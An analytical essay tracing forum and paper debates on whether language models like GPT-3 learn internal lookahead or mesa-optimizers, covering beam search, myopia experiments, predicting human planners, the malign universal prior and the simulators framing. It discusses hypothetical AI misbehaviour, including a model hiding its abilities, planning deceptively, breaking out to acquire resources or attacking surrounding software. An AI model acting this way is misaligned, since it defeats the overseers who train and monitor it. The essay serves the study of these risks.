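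### Beam search and the cheese poem

Maxwell's example is a rhyming poem about cheese that has just reached the words "Cheddar is". Greedy generation picks the most probable word at each step, and for a decent language model that word is "orange". Almost nothing rhymes with "orange", which makes the line very hard to rhyme.

Beam search delays the decision by keeping a fixed number (the beam width) of partial continuations. It extends each one by the possible next words, multiplies the probabilities along each resulting continuation, discards all but the best few, and repeats. At the end it returns the continuation with the highest product.

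In an invented example, the model gives "orange" a probability of 0.5 and "marigold" 0.1, and splits the other 0.4 among many words with less than 0.1 each. For brevity, the example treats the whole next line as one step. "Orange" has no good rhyme, so after it the model spreads its probability evenly over fifty mediocre lines. After "marigold", it has four candidate lines.

| Continuation | First word | Next line | Product |
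|---|---|---|---|
| "orange" and any one of the fifty lines | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| "marigold" and its likeliest line | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| "marigold" and its second line | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| "marigold" and its third line | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| "marigold" and its fourth line | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

With a beam width of 2, the search keeps "orange" and "marigold" after the first step. After the second step, it keeps the two most probable continuations, which both start with "marigold". Greedy selection would have chosen "orange" and ended with a continuation a quarter as probable as the best one.

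So far this is only about generating text, which happens after training. Maxwell then asked what happens if the poem is in the training data and its next word really is "marigold". He compared an ordinary model, "naive GPT", with "beam search amplified GPT". The amplified version runs a beam search using the naive model, collects the first words of the surviving continuations, and averages the result with the naive model's own prediction. If the beam search gets a fifth of the weight in the table's example, the probability of "marigold" rises from 0.1 to 0.28 and that of "orange" falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The penalty for the actual word drops from 2.303 to 1.273.

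Gradient descent also raises the probability of the word that actually came next. Maxwell concluded that, in a case like this one, each update shifts the weights towards the kind of computation that would make the amplified model's predictions. This is the weakest step in his argument, because many changes to the weights would make "marigold" more probable, and most of them are unrelated to search. Maxwell partly conceded this, saying that he didn't know how often such cases arise and that it might usually be easier for the network to learn which words are easy to rhyme.

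Maxwell had a reason to think a transformer could carry out beam search. Methods such as simulated annealing need a long series of steps, each depending on the last, and a forward pass has room for only a limited number. Beam search needs far fewer because it can extend its candidates in parallel. Maxwell also thought that attention, which picks out the data that scores highest on some criterion and passes it on for more processing, sounded a lot like beam search. The number of layers would still limit how far ahead the network could look.

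### From rhymes to plans

Looking ahead to find rhymes is not very alarming, but Maxwell worried that the same machinery might then turn up elsewhere. Suppose the training text includes chess problems of the form "black to move and win in six turns", followed by the solution. A network with some general form of lookahead could use it to search for games in which black wins against good play, and training would reward this because it helps to predict the solution. The network would then be planning, although nobody had trained it to play chess. In other contexts it might search for whatever idea best fits some description, including a harmful one. Maxwell also imagined an agent arising inside the model and looking for ways to attack the software around it, particularly if the training text described such attacks.

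In the comments, Maxwell returned to orthonormal's idea of a GPT that plans its stories. He expected that GPT-4 would either still be unable to plan a story through to a satisfying ending or develop some internal lookahead, probably not exactly beam search, that worked for many kinds of writing. He thought the lookahead would be general because one general procedure takes fewer parameters than many special ones. He didn't say which outcome was more likely.

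The saving in parameters may be smaller than he supposed. As the sceptic under "Conditions for Mesa-Optimization" had pointed out, a search requires information about which options are available, what they lead to and how good the results are. All three differ between chess and verse, so a model with a shared routine for comparing candidates would still have to learn most of this separately for each.

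### Text as weather

Nostalgebraist, who had argued that GPT-3 locates tasks rather than learning them, doubted that beam search would help a language model at all. He compared language modelling to weather forecasting. Even the best possible forecast quickly gets worse as it looks further ahead, so a predictor that is extremely good over a short range will do little better than guessing over a range a few times as long. If, for illustration, a model got each word right 60 per cent of the time, its chance of getting ten in a row would be about 0.6 per cent.

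He gave two reasons why text behaves like this. First, people write to tell readers something, and readers would stop reading if they could work out the end of a text from its beginning. Second, even a model that could predict exactly what any given person would write next couldn't determine from the text alone who the author was, or whether the author was a person at all. In chess, thinking ahead can find an objectively good move, but a language model has to guess what a particular author will write next, and after a few words its guess will almost certainly differ from the actual text.

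He didn't even accept that "orange" was a bad guess, since it would be right if the author was trying to illustrate Maxwell's point about rhymes. And in Maxwell's own post, the text after "Cheddar is" was an ellipsis, which searching for a rhyme would not have predicted.

Maxwell replied that lookahead could be inaccurate as long as it slightly improved the next-word probabilities. He also suggested that a system with short lookahead might easily develop longer lookahead by chance, though his intuition was that this applied to recurrent networks and not to transformers. Nostalgebraist agreed about transformers.

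They disagreed more about authorship. Maxwell asked whether OpenAI had stripped titles and bylines from the training text. Nostalgebraist said he was making a more philosophical point, that a byline is just more text and doesn't guarantee who wrote what follows. He demonstrated this by putting the title and byline of Maxwell's post into his own comment. Maxwell answered that his name in a byline still makes it far more likely that he is the author, and that if people can judge when a byline is a trick, a language model could too.

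Maxwell is right about bylines, since evidence can be useful without being conclusive. On the larger point, nostalgebraist makes a good case against looking ahead word by word, as beam search does. But some features of later text are much easier to predict than its exact words. For example, you can be fairly sure that the next line of a poem will rhyme without knowing what it will say.

Experience with beam search gives nostalgebraist some support. Maxwell noted that OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 didn't seem to offer it. He suggested, with an emoji, that GPT-3 might already be looking ahead internally, so adding beam search made no difference. He also suggested that beam search produces dull text that soon repeats itself, whereas people keep writing things that a model rates as improbable. He admitted that this could count against his main argument, since searching for predictable continuations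 may not help to predict surprising text. Commenters added that beam search works well for translation, where there is something like a right answer, and badly for long, open-ended writing.

### What a correct prediction already contains

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who posts as capybaralet, raised a more fundamental objection. He was sceptical even before reading the post. GPT-3's training rewards it for matching the probability of the next token given the tokens so far. Krueger argued that this probability already reflects everything that might come later, so a model that has it right can't gain anything from a beam search. He based this on conservation of expected evidence, the principle that your current probability for something must equal the average of the probabilities you might have after seeing more evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

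Suppose a text about a zoo has reached "The animal in the cage is", and the next noun will be "tiger" with probability 0.7, "orangutan" with 0.2 or "elephant" with 0.1. If the writer's grammar is perfect, the correct next-word probabilities are 0.7 for "a" and 0.3 for "an", because only "tiger" takes "a". Looking ahead to the noun doesn't change them. After "a", the noun is certain to be "tiger". After "an", it is "orangutan" with probability 2/3 and "elephant" with 1/3. The three continuations therefore have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which again add up to 0.7 for "a" and 0.3 for "an".

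A real beam search does worse. With a beam width of 2, it keeps "a tiger" and "an orangutan" and drops "an elephant", so the share of "a" among the remaining phrases becomes 0.7 / 0.9, or 0.778. A model that used this as its probability for "a" would raise its average penalty from 0.611 to 0.627.

Krueger's principle doesn't explain how a network arrives at 0.7. To get the article right across many passages, the network has to carry information about the coming noun, or at least about its first sound. Krueger acknowledged in the same comment that estimating the probabilities efficiently in a single forward pass might sometimes involve approximations to beam search, and Maxwell replied that this was the possibility his post explored. The approximation could be modest, though. In the zoo example, a network could hold three weighted guesses about the animal at once and add up the weights of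 those that start with a vowel, without comparing any plans.

### Predictors that are not yet correct

Maxwell answered Krueger's objection by saying that nothing can improve a perfect predictor, but that the predictors produced during training are imperfect and, with current technology, so is the final one. He was talking about the structures that training might favour along the way. If lookahead helped at any stage, the network might acquire it then and later use it for other purposes.

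This is a good reply, but it needs a further condition. Any model that predicts one word at a time, however bad, gives each continuation a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words. Adding up the probabilities of every continuation that starts with a given word gives back the probability the model assigned to that word. In the cheese poem, the fifty lines after "orange" have a probability of 0.01 each, for a total of 0.5, and the four lines after "marigold" add up to 0.1. A complete and faithful lookahead therefore returns the naive model's forecast, including its mistakes.

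Maxwell's amplified model gets a different answer only because it discards most of the continuations. This shifts probability towards words that have a few very predictable continuations, which helps only if the naive model gave those words too little probability. With the numbers above, the amplified forecast is better on average if "marigold" is the right word more than about 18 per cent of the time in such passages, and worse otherwise.

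Lookahead can help more when a network has information about later words but isn't yet using it to predict the current one. Suppose one part of a half-trained network has the right odds for the zoo animals, but the part that predicts the article relies mostly on how common "a" is in English and gives it a probability of 0.9. The average penalty for the article is then 0.765. If the network learns to pass the odds for the animals to the part that predicts the article, the penalty falls to 0.611.

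Nostalgebraist's follow-up questioned this kind of arrangement. He wrote that supposing a network uses a lookahead to account for later text means imagining an otherwise good predictor that doesn't yet account for that text, with a search running on top. He saw no reason for the computation to be divided this way, since the benefits are small and an internal beam search would need many parameters. A gradual improvement in how information about the noun reaches the article seems much easier for gradient descent to find.

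Another commenter asked Maxwell why an improvement in performance should be enough, since many conceivable programs would perform better but gradient descent would never find them. Maxwell thought the answer would depend on complicated details of the training landscape, and that "hoping and praying" was not a robust safety plan. The commenter agreed, but still wanted to know how likely the bad outcome was.

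Part of this could be tested. Maxwell had proposed building the amplified model and checking whether it gave real text a higher probability than the original model did, preferably with GPT-2 in case GPT-3 was already looking ahead. Nobody in the thread reported trying it. A higher probability would have shown that predictions like these could lower the training loss, but not that any network had learned to search for them.

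### Training against lookahead

Much of Maxwell's post is about how to remove the incentive he had described. His simplest idea was to have the model predict missing words from the text on both sides, as Google's BERT model does, instead of predicting the next word. A model that is given the following line has less incentive to predict it. Some incentive would remain, for example where the missing word is a strong player's chess move. Maxwell thought that BERT might even write better because it could revise. In the comments he imagined a model that designs an aircraft, engine first and then wings. A model that writes from left to right can fit the wings to the engine, but only one that edits can then change the engine to suit the wings.

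His other idea borrows the term "stunting" from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. It went through five versions.

1. Run the amplified model alongside the naive one during training. If the amplified model gives the actual next word a higher probability, skip the update.
2. Add a penalty that pushes the model away from whatever the amplified model predicts. Maxwell saw a risk here, because a network might learn to imitate the beam search in order to avoid its answers.
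3. Allow updates in both directions, but rescale them so that on average they move the model neither towards the amplified model nor away from it.
4. Replace the narrow beam with samples from an unlimited one, so that the method also covers words a narrow beam would miss.
5. Train a separate "lookahead amplifier" to improve on the naive model by any kind of lookahead it can find, and balance the updates against that. Users would then get the naive model and the amplifier together.

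The first version would skip the "marigold" update because 0.28 is higher than 0.1. But it would also skip the update if it only taught the network that "marigold" is easy to rhyme. The rule compares predictions, so it can't distinguish a network that is learning to search from one that is learning a harmless heuristic. In the fourth version, if the samples follow the model's own probabilities, their first words reproduce the naive forecast, so there is nothing to balance. The fifth avoids this problem because a separately trained amplifier can contain information that the naive model doesn't.

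Maxwell raised two objections himself. A model might optimize in some way that isn't lookahead, for example by working out what a newly discovered animal must be like to predict its description. And if a search outside the network replaces the one inside, the whole system is still searching and could produce a harmful plan. He preferred the outside search because people would know what it was maximizing and could turn its strength up or down without retraining.

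A commenter with about eight months' experience of language modelling thought the second version probably wouldn't work, because in practice, pushing a model from its top answer to the next best one tended to spread probability over everything, including the bad answers. The commenter also expected that any training that rewards better predictions would encourage some kind of lookahead, and that a network prevented from matching beam search would learn a kind that beam search doesn't detect. The commenter thought it would be more useful to set up a case where mesa-optimization definitely occurs and test the remedies on that. Maxwell suggested using travelling salesman problems, where the task is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities, and training a network of GPT's design to predict the cities on the best route in order. He suspected GPT would be biased towards heuristics, so the test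 needed a problem on which heuristics don't help much.

Krueger thought that preventing mesa-optimization completely looked "mad hard", and he wasn't sure it was necessary. He would start to worry about internal lookahead when it included things outside the intended software, such as the hardware or the people using it. Until then, he preferred to manage incentives so that the model had no reason to learn to control its physical surroundings. As long as it had no such reason and didn't yet understand those surroundings, he thought, simple measures such as training on a fixed dataset could make it harder for the model to learn anything significant about them. Maxwell was less optimistic. Training has a random element, and an optimizer with the wrong goal may be very close to one with the right goal, so good incentives might still produce the wrong one. He would rather detect mesa-optimizers,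 or deprive them of computation, while they were still incompetent. The exchange ended shortly afterwards with the remark that they were talking past each other.

### Concepts that span many words

Another participant, apparently the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, took a position between Maxwell's and nostalgebraist's. Maxwell had said it was unclear how often lookahead would help. Byrnes answered "very frequently, perhaps universally", and gave the example of choosing between "a" and "an", which depends on a word that hasn't appeared yet. He thought most sentences require some idea of how the rest of the sentence will go.

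But he didn't think GPT did this by beam search. He thought it used concepts spanning many tokens, such as the cadence of the sentence, the idea it conveys, or an unfinished idiom. Training would reward the model for finding the right concepts for its place in the text and for choosing a word that fits them. This avoids most of nostalgebraist's objection, because a concept such as "this is turning into a question" can be right even when every word it forecasts is wrong.

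Maxwell classed all this as learned heuristics. By "lookahead" he nearly always meant the kind that amounts to mesa-optimization, and he worried less about heuristics because a network can't so easily adapt them to plan in an unexpected domain. Byrnes then raised a harder case. He asked whether GPT would be a mesa-optimizer if it evaluated several possibilities in parallel, such as a happy ending and a sad one, calculated which was most likely given the text so far, and chose the next word accordingly.

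Maxwell said the question probably didn't have a yes-or-no answer. In a trivial sense, attention already optimizes when it selects which parts of the input to use. He cared whether the ability to consider several possibilities would carry over to other domains, which depends on whether the model implements it more like beam search or more like a set of heuristics adapted to text.

Byrnes thought that it would carry over because of the transformer design itself, rather than because GPT builds a search engine and then applies it to language. In his view, transformers tend to solve problems by processing several possibilities in parallel and picking the best, and practically every domain is useful for predicting text. He guessed that GPT-3 contains machinery that does this for the question of how to fix an oil leak. He didn't expect GPT-3 to attack the software around it, because he doubted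 that it could come to understand its own situation.

Byrnes called this selection, but his description is loose enough to cover the zoo example, where a network considers three animals and adds up some probabilities without searching for a best option. To count as a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense, the network would also have to rank the possibilities by an objective. Maxwell's test of whether the ability transfers is easier to apply than the definition, but a good general model of the world might pass it without searching.

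### Testing "a" and "an"

Unlike the other examples, the choice of article was something anyone with access to GPT-3 could test. Late in 2020 another reader ran an experiment based on Byrnes's idea and reported that GPT-3 probably does look ahead. The reader soon posted a second version of the experiment, meant to improve its logic.

Evan R. Murphy and Megan Kinniment revived the argument in 2022 with *Steering Behaviour: Testing for (Non-)Myopia in Language Models*. They call a model myopic if it produces each token using only what it learned in order to minimize the loss on that token. A non-myopic model can accept a higher loss on one token to get a lower total loss over several. They care about this because non-myopia is probably a necessary step toward deceptive alignment. In their view, training on next-token prediction gives a plain model like GPT-3 no obvious incentive to become non-myopic.

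Murphy and Kinniment expected something different from InstructGPT, a series of models that OpenAI had trained further using human feedback on whole responses. In more than 1,000 prompts, they asked models to choose with equal probability between an option labelled "A" and one labelled "B", where one option was polite and the other toxic or false. Three of the four InstructGPT models leaned noticeably away from the toxic option, while the plain GPT-3 models didn't. At first this looked like foresight, since the letter "A" is harmless and the offensive words would come only later. Then they realized that a myopic model could do the same by giving "A" a lower probability because it appears next to toxic text in the prompt. They began a second experiment to separate the two explanations, with some prompts that implied the model would have to repeat the whole option.

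Gwern thought there was a simpler way to make the point about plain models, and tried it on GPT-3. One prompt described a fierce orange predator from India and ended with "The animal in the cage is". GPT-3 favoured "a", which is correct before "tiger". When he made it continue from "an", it wrote "Indian tiger". Another prompt described a clever orange ape from Indonesia. Based on how common the two articles are in English, he expected GPT-3 to favour "a" by about 95 to 5, or "an" by the same margin if it had correctly foreseen "orangutan". It favoured "a" by only 55 to 45, and went on to write "orangutan" after either article. He attributed the nearly even split to the many published texts, some from reputable organizations, that say "a orangutan".

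The tiger result proves little, because the base rate also favours "a". The ape result is better evidence, since a model that went only by the base rate would have given "an" about 5 per cent rather than 45. But Gwern tried only a couple of prompts, on a service that kept failing under the load from ChatGPT, and he acknowledged that their wording differed. Phrases such as "great ape" might make "an" more likely through simple word statistics, even if nothing in the network represents an orangutan. He suggested a cleaner test in which a single artificial token at the start of the prompt determines whether the last word begins with a vowel. This would remove the shortcut, but it still couldn't distinguish a search from a set of parallel guesses. Researchers had to look inside the models to do that, as they did in later work on planning.

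A commenter then asked how any of this could be evidence of non-myopia, since the model is just getting "an" right, and "an" is the next token. Gwern replied that he was arguing against the claim that such a model represents only the next token. Murphy and Kinniment answered that this wasn't their definition of myopia. One of them said that inferring "orangutan" helps the model predict "an", which is different from sacrificing some accuracy on "an" to do better on "orangutan". So GPT-3 could be inferring later words all the time and still be myopic in the sense that Murphy and Kinniment considered important for safety.

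They suggested a way to test whether plain models really sacrifice accuracy on one token to make later tokens easier to predict. Suppose the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training text, and in one of those cases it is followed by a strange symbol and then a long string of the letter "a". A model that made such sacrifices might predict the symbol far too often, because the letters after it are easy to predict. But next-token training doesn't reward this. Raising the symbol's probability to one half would add about 0.69 to the model's average penalty after every "this", and the string of letters would still appear only once, because the training documents are fixed.

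Another commenter made a more general version of this argument, close to Krueger's from 2020. The loss used to train language models is "proper", which means that a model minimizes it on average by giving the true probabilities. The true probability of "a tiger" is the probability of "a" times the probability of "tiger" after "a". A model that minimizes its loss on the whole phrase therefore gives "a" the same probability as one that minimizes its loss on each word separately, and the commenter concluded that greedy and lookahead prediction do not differ. This is correct for an ideal predictor. But a real network has limited capacity, and later positions can reuse the intermediate results of earlier ones. Training could therefore favour some work at "a" that only helps predict "tiger", even if it makes the prediction of "a" slightly worse. The network would still only be preparing for text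 that is already fixed.

One commenter pointed out that generating text with beam search can remove nearly all myopia within a sentence, and found it hard to believe that this would make a meaningful difference to safety. Murphy and Kinniment weren't sure they understood the objection. In the discussion with Gwern, one of them also noted a risk that myopia doesn't remove. A model optimizing only its prediction of the next token might still simulate someone who makes plans, if it has to predict that person's words.

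## 2020 to 2023: does predicting what people write require an optimizer inside?

A model that optimizes only its prediction of the next token may still have to predict people who make plans. Several contributors took this as a reason to expect mesa-optimizers in language models. They argued that people pursue goals, so a program that predicts them well enough must include something that pursues goals too. "Risks from Learned Optimization" had already listed predicting humans among the conditions that favour a mesa-optimizer, and this condition is presumably one that Hubinger thought language modelling meets.

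Nobody set out the argument in full at the time, but its pieces recur in posts and comments over several years. Put together, it goes like this:

1. People usually write in pursuit of goals, and they choose their words to serve those goals.
2. To predict such a person well, a model has to work out what the person would do to reach the goal.
3. As prediction approaches perfection, this takes computation at least as capable as the person's own.
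4. A model that predicts people well enough therefore contains an optimizer.

### A chess player's next move

Chess is a good test of these steps because the internet has many written game records and everyone agrees on what the players want.

A chess player chooses moves to win, though even strong players repeat openings from memory and blunder when short of time. Text in general fits the first premise less well, because some of what a model has to predict, such as the year in a timestamp, isn't anyone's attempt to achieve anything.

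Whether a predictor of chess moves has to work out the best move depends on who is playing. Suppose White has 30 legal moves and only one forces a win. Suppose also that a strong player finds that move 80 per cent of the time and a beginner 10 per cent, and that when they miss it, they are equally likely to play any of the other 29.

| Predictor | Probability it gives the winning move | Average penalty, strong player | Average penalty, beginner |
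|---|---|---|---|
| Uses rules of thumb | 0.1 | 2.537 | 3.356 |
| Searches, and assumes the player finds the win | 0.99 | 1.603 | 7.176 |
| Searches, and adjusts for the player | 0.8 or 0.1 | 1.174 | 3.356 |

For the strong player, a predictor that searches for the win cuts the penalty by more than a third, and allowing for the player's mistakes cuts it further. For the beginner, rules of thumb predict moves as well as any other method, and a predictor that assumes perfect play does more than twice as badly.

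So training rewards a model for working out what a calculating player would do. But a network might also arrive at 0.8, and receive the same penalty, by recognizing the position from thousands of similar ones without comparing any moves. Researchers would have to examine a trained chess network to find out which it does.

The premise about capability concerns perfect prediction, which no network achieves. To predict a grandmaster's moves perfectly, a model would have to compute in a single forward pass what the grandmaster works out in half an hour. A model that predicts much less accurately can use whatever shortcuts take the least computation. Even a perfect predictor only has to match the grandmaster's moves, and it might do so by a different method.

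### Three meanings of "contains an optimizer"

People on the forum often ran together three conclusions that need different evidence.

- The model represents optimizers. Its activations encode the fact that White is a strong player who is trying to win. A sports journalist can know this too and be unable to find a single good move.
- The model runs an optimizer when the text calls for one. To predict White's move, it generates candidates and ranks them by White's chances. On the next move it ranks them by Black's chances, and when the game record gives way to a recipe, the search stops.
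- The model has a goal of its own. It ranks its options by a criterion that stays the same whatever the text is about. The goal might be accurate prediction. It might also be something unrelated, which would tend to raise the loss unless the model predicted well anyway in order to get through training.

At most, the chess argument shows that a model would benefit from running an optimizer while it predicts a calculating player's move. Such an optimizer might meet the 2019 definition as worded, because its search would use an explicit objective. But the model would take that objective from the text and keep it only as long as predicting the text required. The argument's four steps don't show that the model would have a goal that outlasts the game, and most of the dangers described in 2019 come from such a goal.

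### July 2020: GPT-3 and the graphing calculator

In July 2020 a LessWrong user asked, "Is the work on AI alignment relevant to GPT?" Alignment researchers talked about an AI's goals, utility function and capacity to deceive, and the user could see none of these in GPT-3.

One reply was that much of the work was relevant because it prepares for systems smarter than GPT-3. A sceptic answered with a deliberately silly comparison to someone who warns that your graphing calculator is safe only because it is too stupid to realize that murdering you would help it multiply numbers. This person is misusing words like "goal" and "stupid", and the sceptic suspected that some of the talk about GPT-3 had the same problem in a less obvious form.

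The first commenter replied that we know the calculator has no goals because engineers programmed its operations directly, whereas all we know about GPT-3 is that training reinforced it for predicting words correctly. The commenter was fairly confident that larger versions would develop a very good model of the world, but "rather uncertain" about goal-directed behaviour. The reply is a fair answer to the calculator comparison, but it establishes only that a text predictor could have goals, not that training would give it any.

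### Why the universal prior might be malign

The same commenter gave a more exotic reason for concern, that "the universal prior is malign". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made this argument in 2016 about an idealized predictor called Solomonoff induction.

This predictor starts with every computer program that might generate the data and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. The universal prior is this set of starting weights. The predictor then throws out the programs that got any of the data so far wrong and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest.

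Some short programs simulate entire universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in some of them. If the beings work out that someone in another universe relies on a predictor that uses these programs, they can try to influence that person. They make the part of their universe that the program reads out match the person's data exactly, then change that part at a moment that matters to them.

Suppose that an honest program, which simulates our physics and then picks out the right data stream, takes 1,000 bits, and the program containing the beings takes 990. Both have fitted all the data so far, so the evidence can't distinguish between them. The shorter one has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight, so the beings almost entirely determine the prediction. Christiano thinks their program could be shorter, roughly because the honest program needs many bits to specify which data stream to predict,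 while the beings can work out for themselves which streams are worth imitating.

GPT-3 can't do anything like this, because a forward pass is too small a computation to simulate a universe. The commenter conceded that GPT's implicit prior probably wasn't the universal prior, but thought that similar worries might apply, since many models of the world fit the training text equally well but make different predictions about what comes next.

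In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues describe a related problem for language models, which they call anthropic capture. A predictor may assign some probability to its data coming from a simulation. A future AI could exploit this by running many such simulations and deciding what happens in them. Whether a model is vulnerable depends on how it represents the source of its data. Simulations elsewhere are irrelevant to a model that predicts what will appear on certain physical websites, but a model that runs a general search over everything that might explain the data will include them as a side effect. Hubinger and his co-authors doubt that careful prompting could fix this, because whatever the prompt describes could also happen in a simulation.

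In Christiano's scenario, beings inside one of the predictor's hypotheses have a dangerous goal that the predictor itself doesn't share. So a model might be dangerous because of an optimizer it runs, even if the model has no goal of its own. But the argument requires a predictor powerful enough to reason about such beings in detail, and GPT-3 was far less capable than that.

### Asking GPT-N for an Alignment Forum post

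The same month, Matthew Barnett, who had come up with the lunar lander example, asked what could go wrong if someone had a much more powerful successor, GPT-N, write a post for the Alignment Forum. One commenter answered that the most obvious risk was that GPT-N might be running a superintelligent mesa-optimizer that understood its situation. The commenter didn't think this very likely for the next few versions, "or possibly ever", because the training is myopic.

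One suggested mesa-objective was to predict the next token. GPT-N might then try to break out of its computer and acquire resources to predict that token better, all within a single inference step. The single-step requirement seems to rule out this example, because a model that cares only about the current token has no use for resources that arrive after it has produced that token.

The original commenter thought the objective didn't matter much. They argued that language is so hard that any system that masters it is probably doing something agent-like inside, and that the agent-like thing may then realize where it is and start plotting. The commenter called this a "fully general argument" that applies whenever a weak learning algorithm solves a hard task, but was very unsure how much weight to give it.

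This reasoning moves in a single sentence from the claim that a model runs agent-like computations to the claim that it has a plan of its own. Working out how a swindler would trick a bank is an agent-like computation, but doing it does not give the model a goal of getting the money.

### Did GPT-3 play dumb?

In a conversation written with GPT-3, a character called John fails to learn how to balance parentheses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, wondered whether GPT-3 was able to balance them but got them wrong because it was predicting what John would say. He offered a cash bounty for an answer but didn't expect anyone to claim it.

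Several people found the question odd because GPT-3 imitates text from the internet, so it will write something stupid if the prompt suggests a stupid speaker. One commenter quoted a tweet by Arthur Breitman, who pointed out that GPT-3 will probably define a monotreme correctly if you ask it directly, but if you have it play your stoner friend, it will predict that the friend doesn't know.

A defender of the question wanted to know how GPT-3 arrived at the wrong answer. It might calculate the right answer and then introduce an error, or it might use a crude method that happens to give the wrong one. A commenter estimated about a 1 per cent chance that anyone could distinguish the two by looking at the weights.

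Suppose John answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong 90 per cent of the time. A model that can work out the right answer can predict his with an average log loss of 0.325, while a model that can't will average 0.693 at best. If John simply guesses, both models get 0.693. Training therefore encourages a model to compute the right answer and conceal it when a character's mistakes are systematic, but not when they are random.

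In a related test, one participant gave GPT-3 a story in which Bob pretends to read a history of the French Revolution in French, a language he doesn't know, and a friend asks him for a summary. Between 20 and 30 per cent of the completions reflected Bob's ignorance to some degree, for example by having him say that he didn't understand the book. Another commenter didn't find the result very persuasive, because he expected GPT-3 to account for a character's ignorance reliably in some situations and not at all in others, and didn't think there was one general ability that it either had or lacked.

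Even if GPT-3 knew how to balance the parentheses, it would have withheld the answer because of John. That would be interesting evidence about how it represents people, but it wouldn't show that GPT-3 wanted anything.

### April 2021: "Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles"

Abram Demski returned to this kind of hidden ability in "Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles", where he also suggested broadening the definition of an inner optimizer. One option was to count any effective strategy that steers towards a misaligned objective, whether or not it uses search. A commenter asked whether that meant anything more than "capable", and proposed "competent policy" instead. Demski decided that he probably also wanted the policy to be non-myopic, in a sense he hadn't yet defined precisely.

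Another definition required represented values, meaning that an inner optimizer stores its objective separately from its model of the world and combines the two to make plans. Demski thought this might be the most useful definition in practice, because it might be the easiest to build a theory around. It would exclude Barnett's lander, which reacts to red ground without representing it as a goal, but would include a chess predictor that stores "White wins" separately from the rules of the game, at least while White is to move. To distinguish a borrowed goal from the model's own, the definition therefore needs a condition about how long the values last.

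Demski thought GPT-3 was almost certainly "hiding its intelligence" in small ways. For example, when a prompt contains spelling mistakes, GPT-3 adds more of its own. To find out how much ability was hidden, he proposed training one model to predict which answers get upvotes on question-and-answer websites, then fine-tuning GPT-3 to write answers that this model rates highly.

If GPT-3 hardly improved, it had few abilities that its earlier answers hadn't shown. If it gave intelligent and helpful answers, especially better ones than those on the websites, Demski would count this as significant evidence that it had contained a kind of inner optimizer all along. If it "woke up" as a human-level conversation partner, he thought people should be very worried, but he was concerned that they would celebrate instead.

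A commenter replied that GPT-3's misspellings are predictions rather than mistakes, because a predictor has no correct spelling that it ought to produce. The commenter also thought that rewarding upvotes might produce "GPT-Flattery". Demski agreed that the spelling came from the training objective, and he had already said in the post that hidden information doesn't imply an inner optimizer. He credited Ajeya Cotra, another safety researcher, with the example of an image classifier, which must contain much more information about a picture than the label it outputs. He wrote that he had no idea whether GPT-3 ran an internal search.

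That concession considerably weakens the experiment. OpenAI produced InstructGPT and ChatGPT by a broadly similar method, with human ratings instead of upvotes, and both were much more helpful than plain GPT-3. This should be alarming on Demski's scale, but it is also what you'd expect if GPT-3 had learned a great deal without being trained to be helpful.

He also made a more speculative argument that a harmful goal could be present before training starts. Suppose a training process could leave a network's behaviour on the normal training data almost unchanged but make it behave badly elsewhere. If training mostly picks out a useful sub-network that was already in the random starting weights, as some versions of the "lottery ticket hypothesis" hold, then the badly behaved sub-network must be there too. Normal training would not select against it, because it does equally well on the normal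 data.

Demski had devised this as an argument against the hypothesis, because the conclusion seemed silly, but then became less sure. A commenter suggested that harmless sub-networks might outnumber the harmful one. The commenter also pointed out that you could perhaps brainwash someone into committing murder on hearing a codeword, but that doesn't make the person a murderer now. Demski accepted that the original version of the hypothesis allowed for this second objection.

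### September 2022: janus puts the goals in the characters

The older literature had sorted AI systems into types such as agents that pursue goals, genies that follow orders, and oracles that answer questions. In *Simulators* (2022), written at the AI safety company Conjecture, the pseudonymous researcher janus argued that GPT is none of these, according to a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

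Janus calls GPT a simulator and the things its text depicts simulacra, by analogy with physics. The laws of physics govern everything a student does, but when the student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student, not to the laws of physics. Similarly, a character in GPT's text can have goals that GPT lacks. GPT can write a villain's scheme and then the accident that ruins it, or a scene between two characters with opposite aims. Janus generalizes this as the prediction orthogonality thesis, according to which a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objectives and any degree of skill up to its own limit.

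This makes it much easier to keep the three conclusions apart. According to janus, questions such as "Does GPT search?" had seemed confusing because people hadn't specified whether they meant the simulator or a simulacrum.

Janus also argued against a popular compromise, once voiced by Gwern, that GPT is an agent that cares only about playing roles. Janus reasoned that an agent that valued correct prediction should want text to become more predictable, try to improve itself, and resist being switched off. GPT's training encourages none of this, because its outputs never affect what it has to predict next. Janus considered an agent behind the roles an extra hypothesis and had seen no evidence for it.

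The argument is good as far as training incentives go, but Janus applied the simulator description to GPT only "insofar as it is inner-aligned", meaning that the model does what its training objective rewards. A model with an unrelated mesa-objective would not meet that condition. Janus left open whether predictive models might have an objective other than prediction, and why mesa-optimizers would form in predictive learning at all. Janus added in a footnote that rewarding accurate outputs might still favour goal-directed reasoning inside the network as a way of producing them.

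A later reviewer on LessWrong thought the post's main thesis was wrong. To the reviewer, a simulator predicts a system by stepping it forward in time, and GPT-4 surely doesn't do arithmetic by simulating the person who wrote the sum. The reviewer thought it mostly just solves the problem. Defenders answered that the reviewer had misread the claim. In their reading, the system being stepped forward is the text, one token at a time, and GPT is the rule that determines each step. This defence works, but it means we learn little from the post about what happens inside a forward pass. For example, a rule that adds one move to the record of a chess game might find that move by search or look it up.

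### Andreas and the incoherent encyclopedia

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas, a researcher at MIT, presented evidence that language models represent whoever wrote a text. He claimed that the models sometimes infer, partially and approximately, the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these inferences then influence what the models write.

Andreas demonstrated this with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another, and the rest believe both sets, even where the two conflict. Each article is an unsigned list of ten propositions by one author. He trained a small recurrent network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles.

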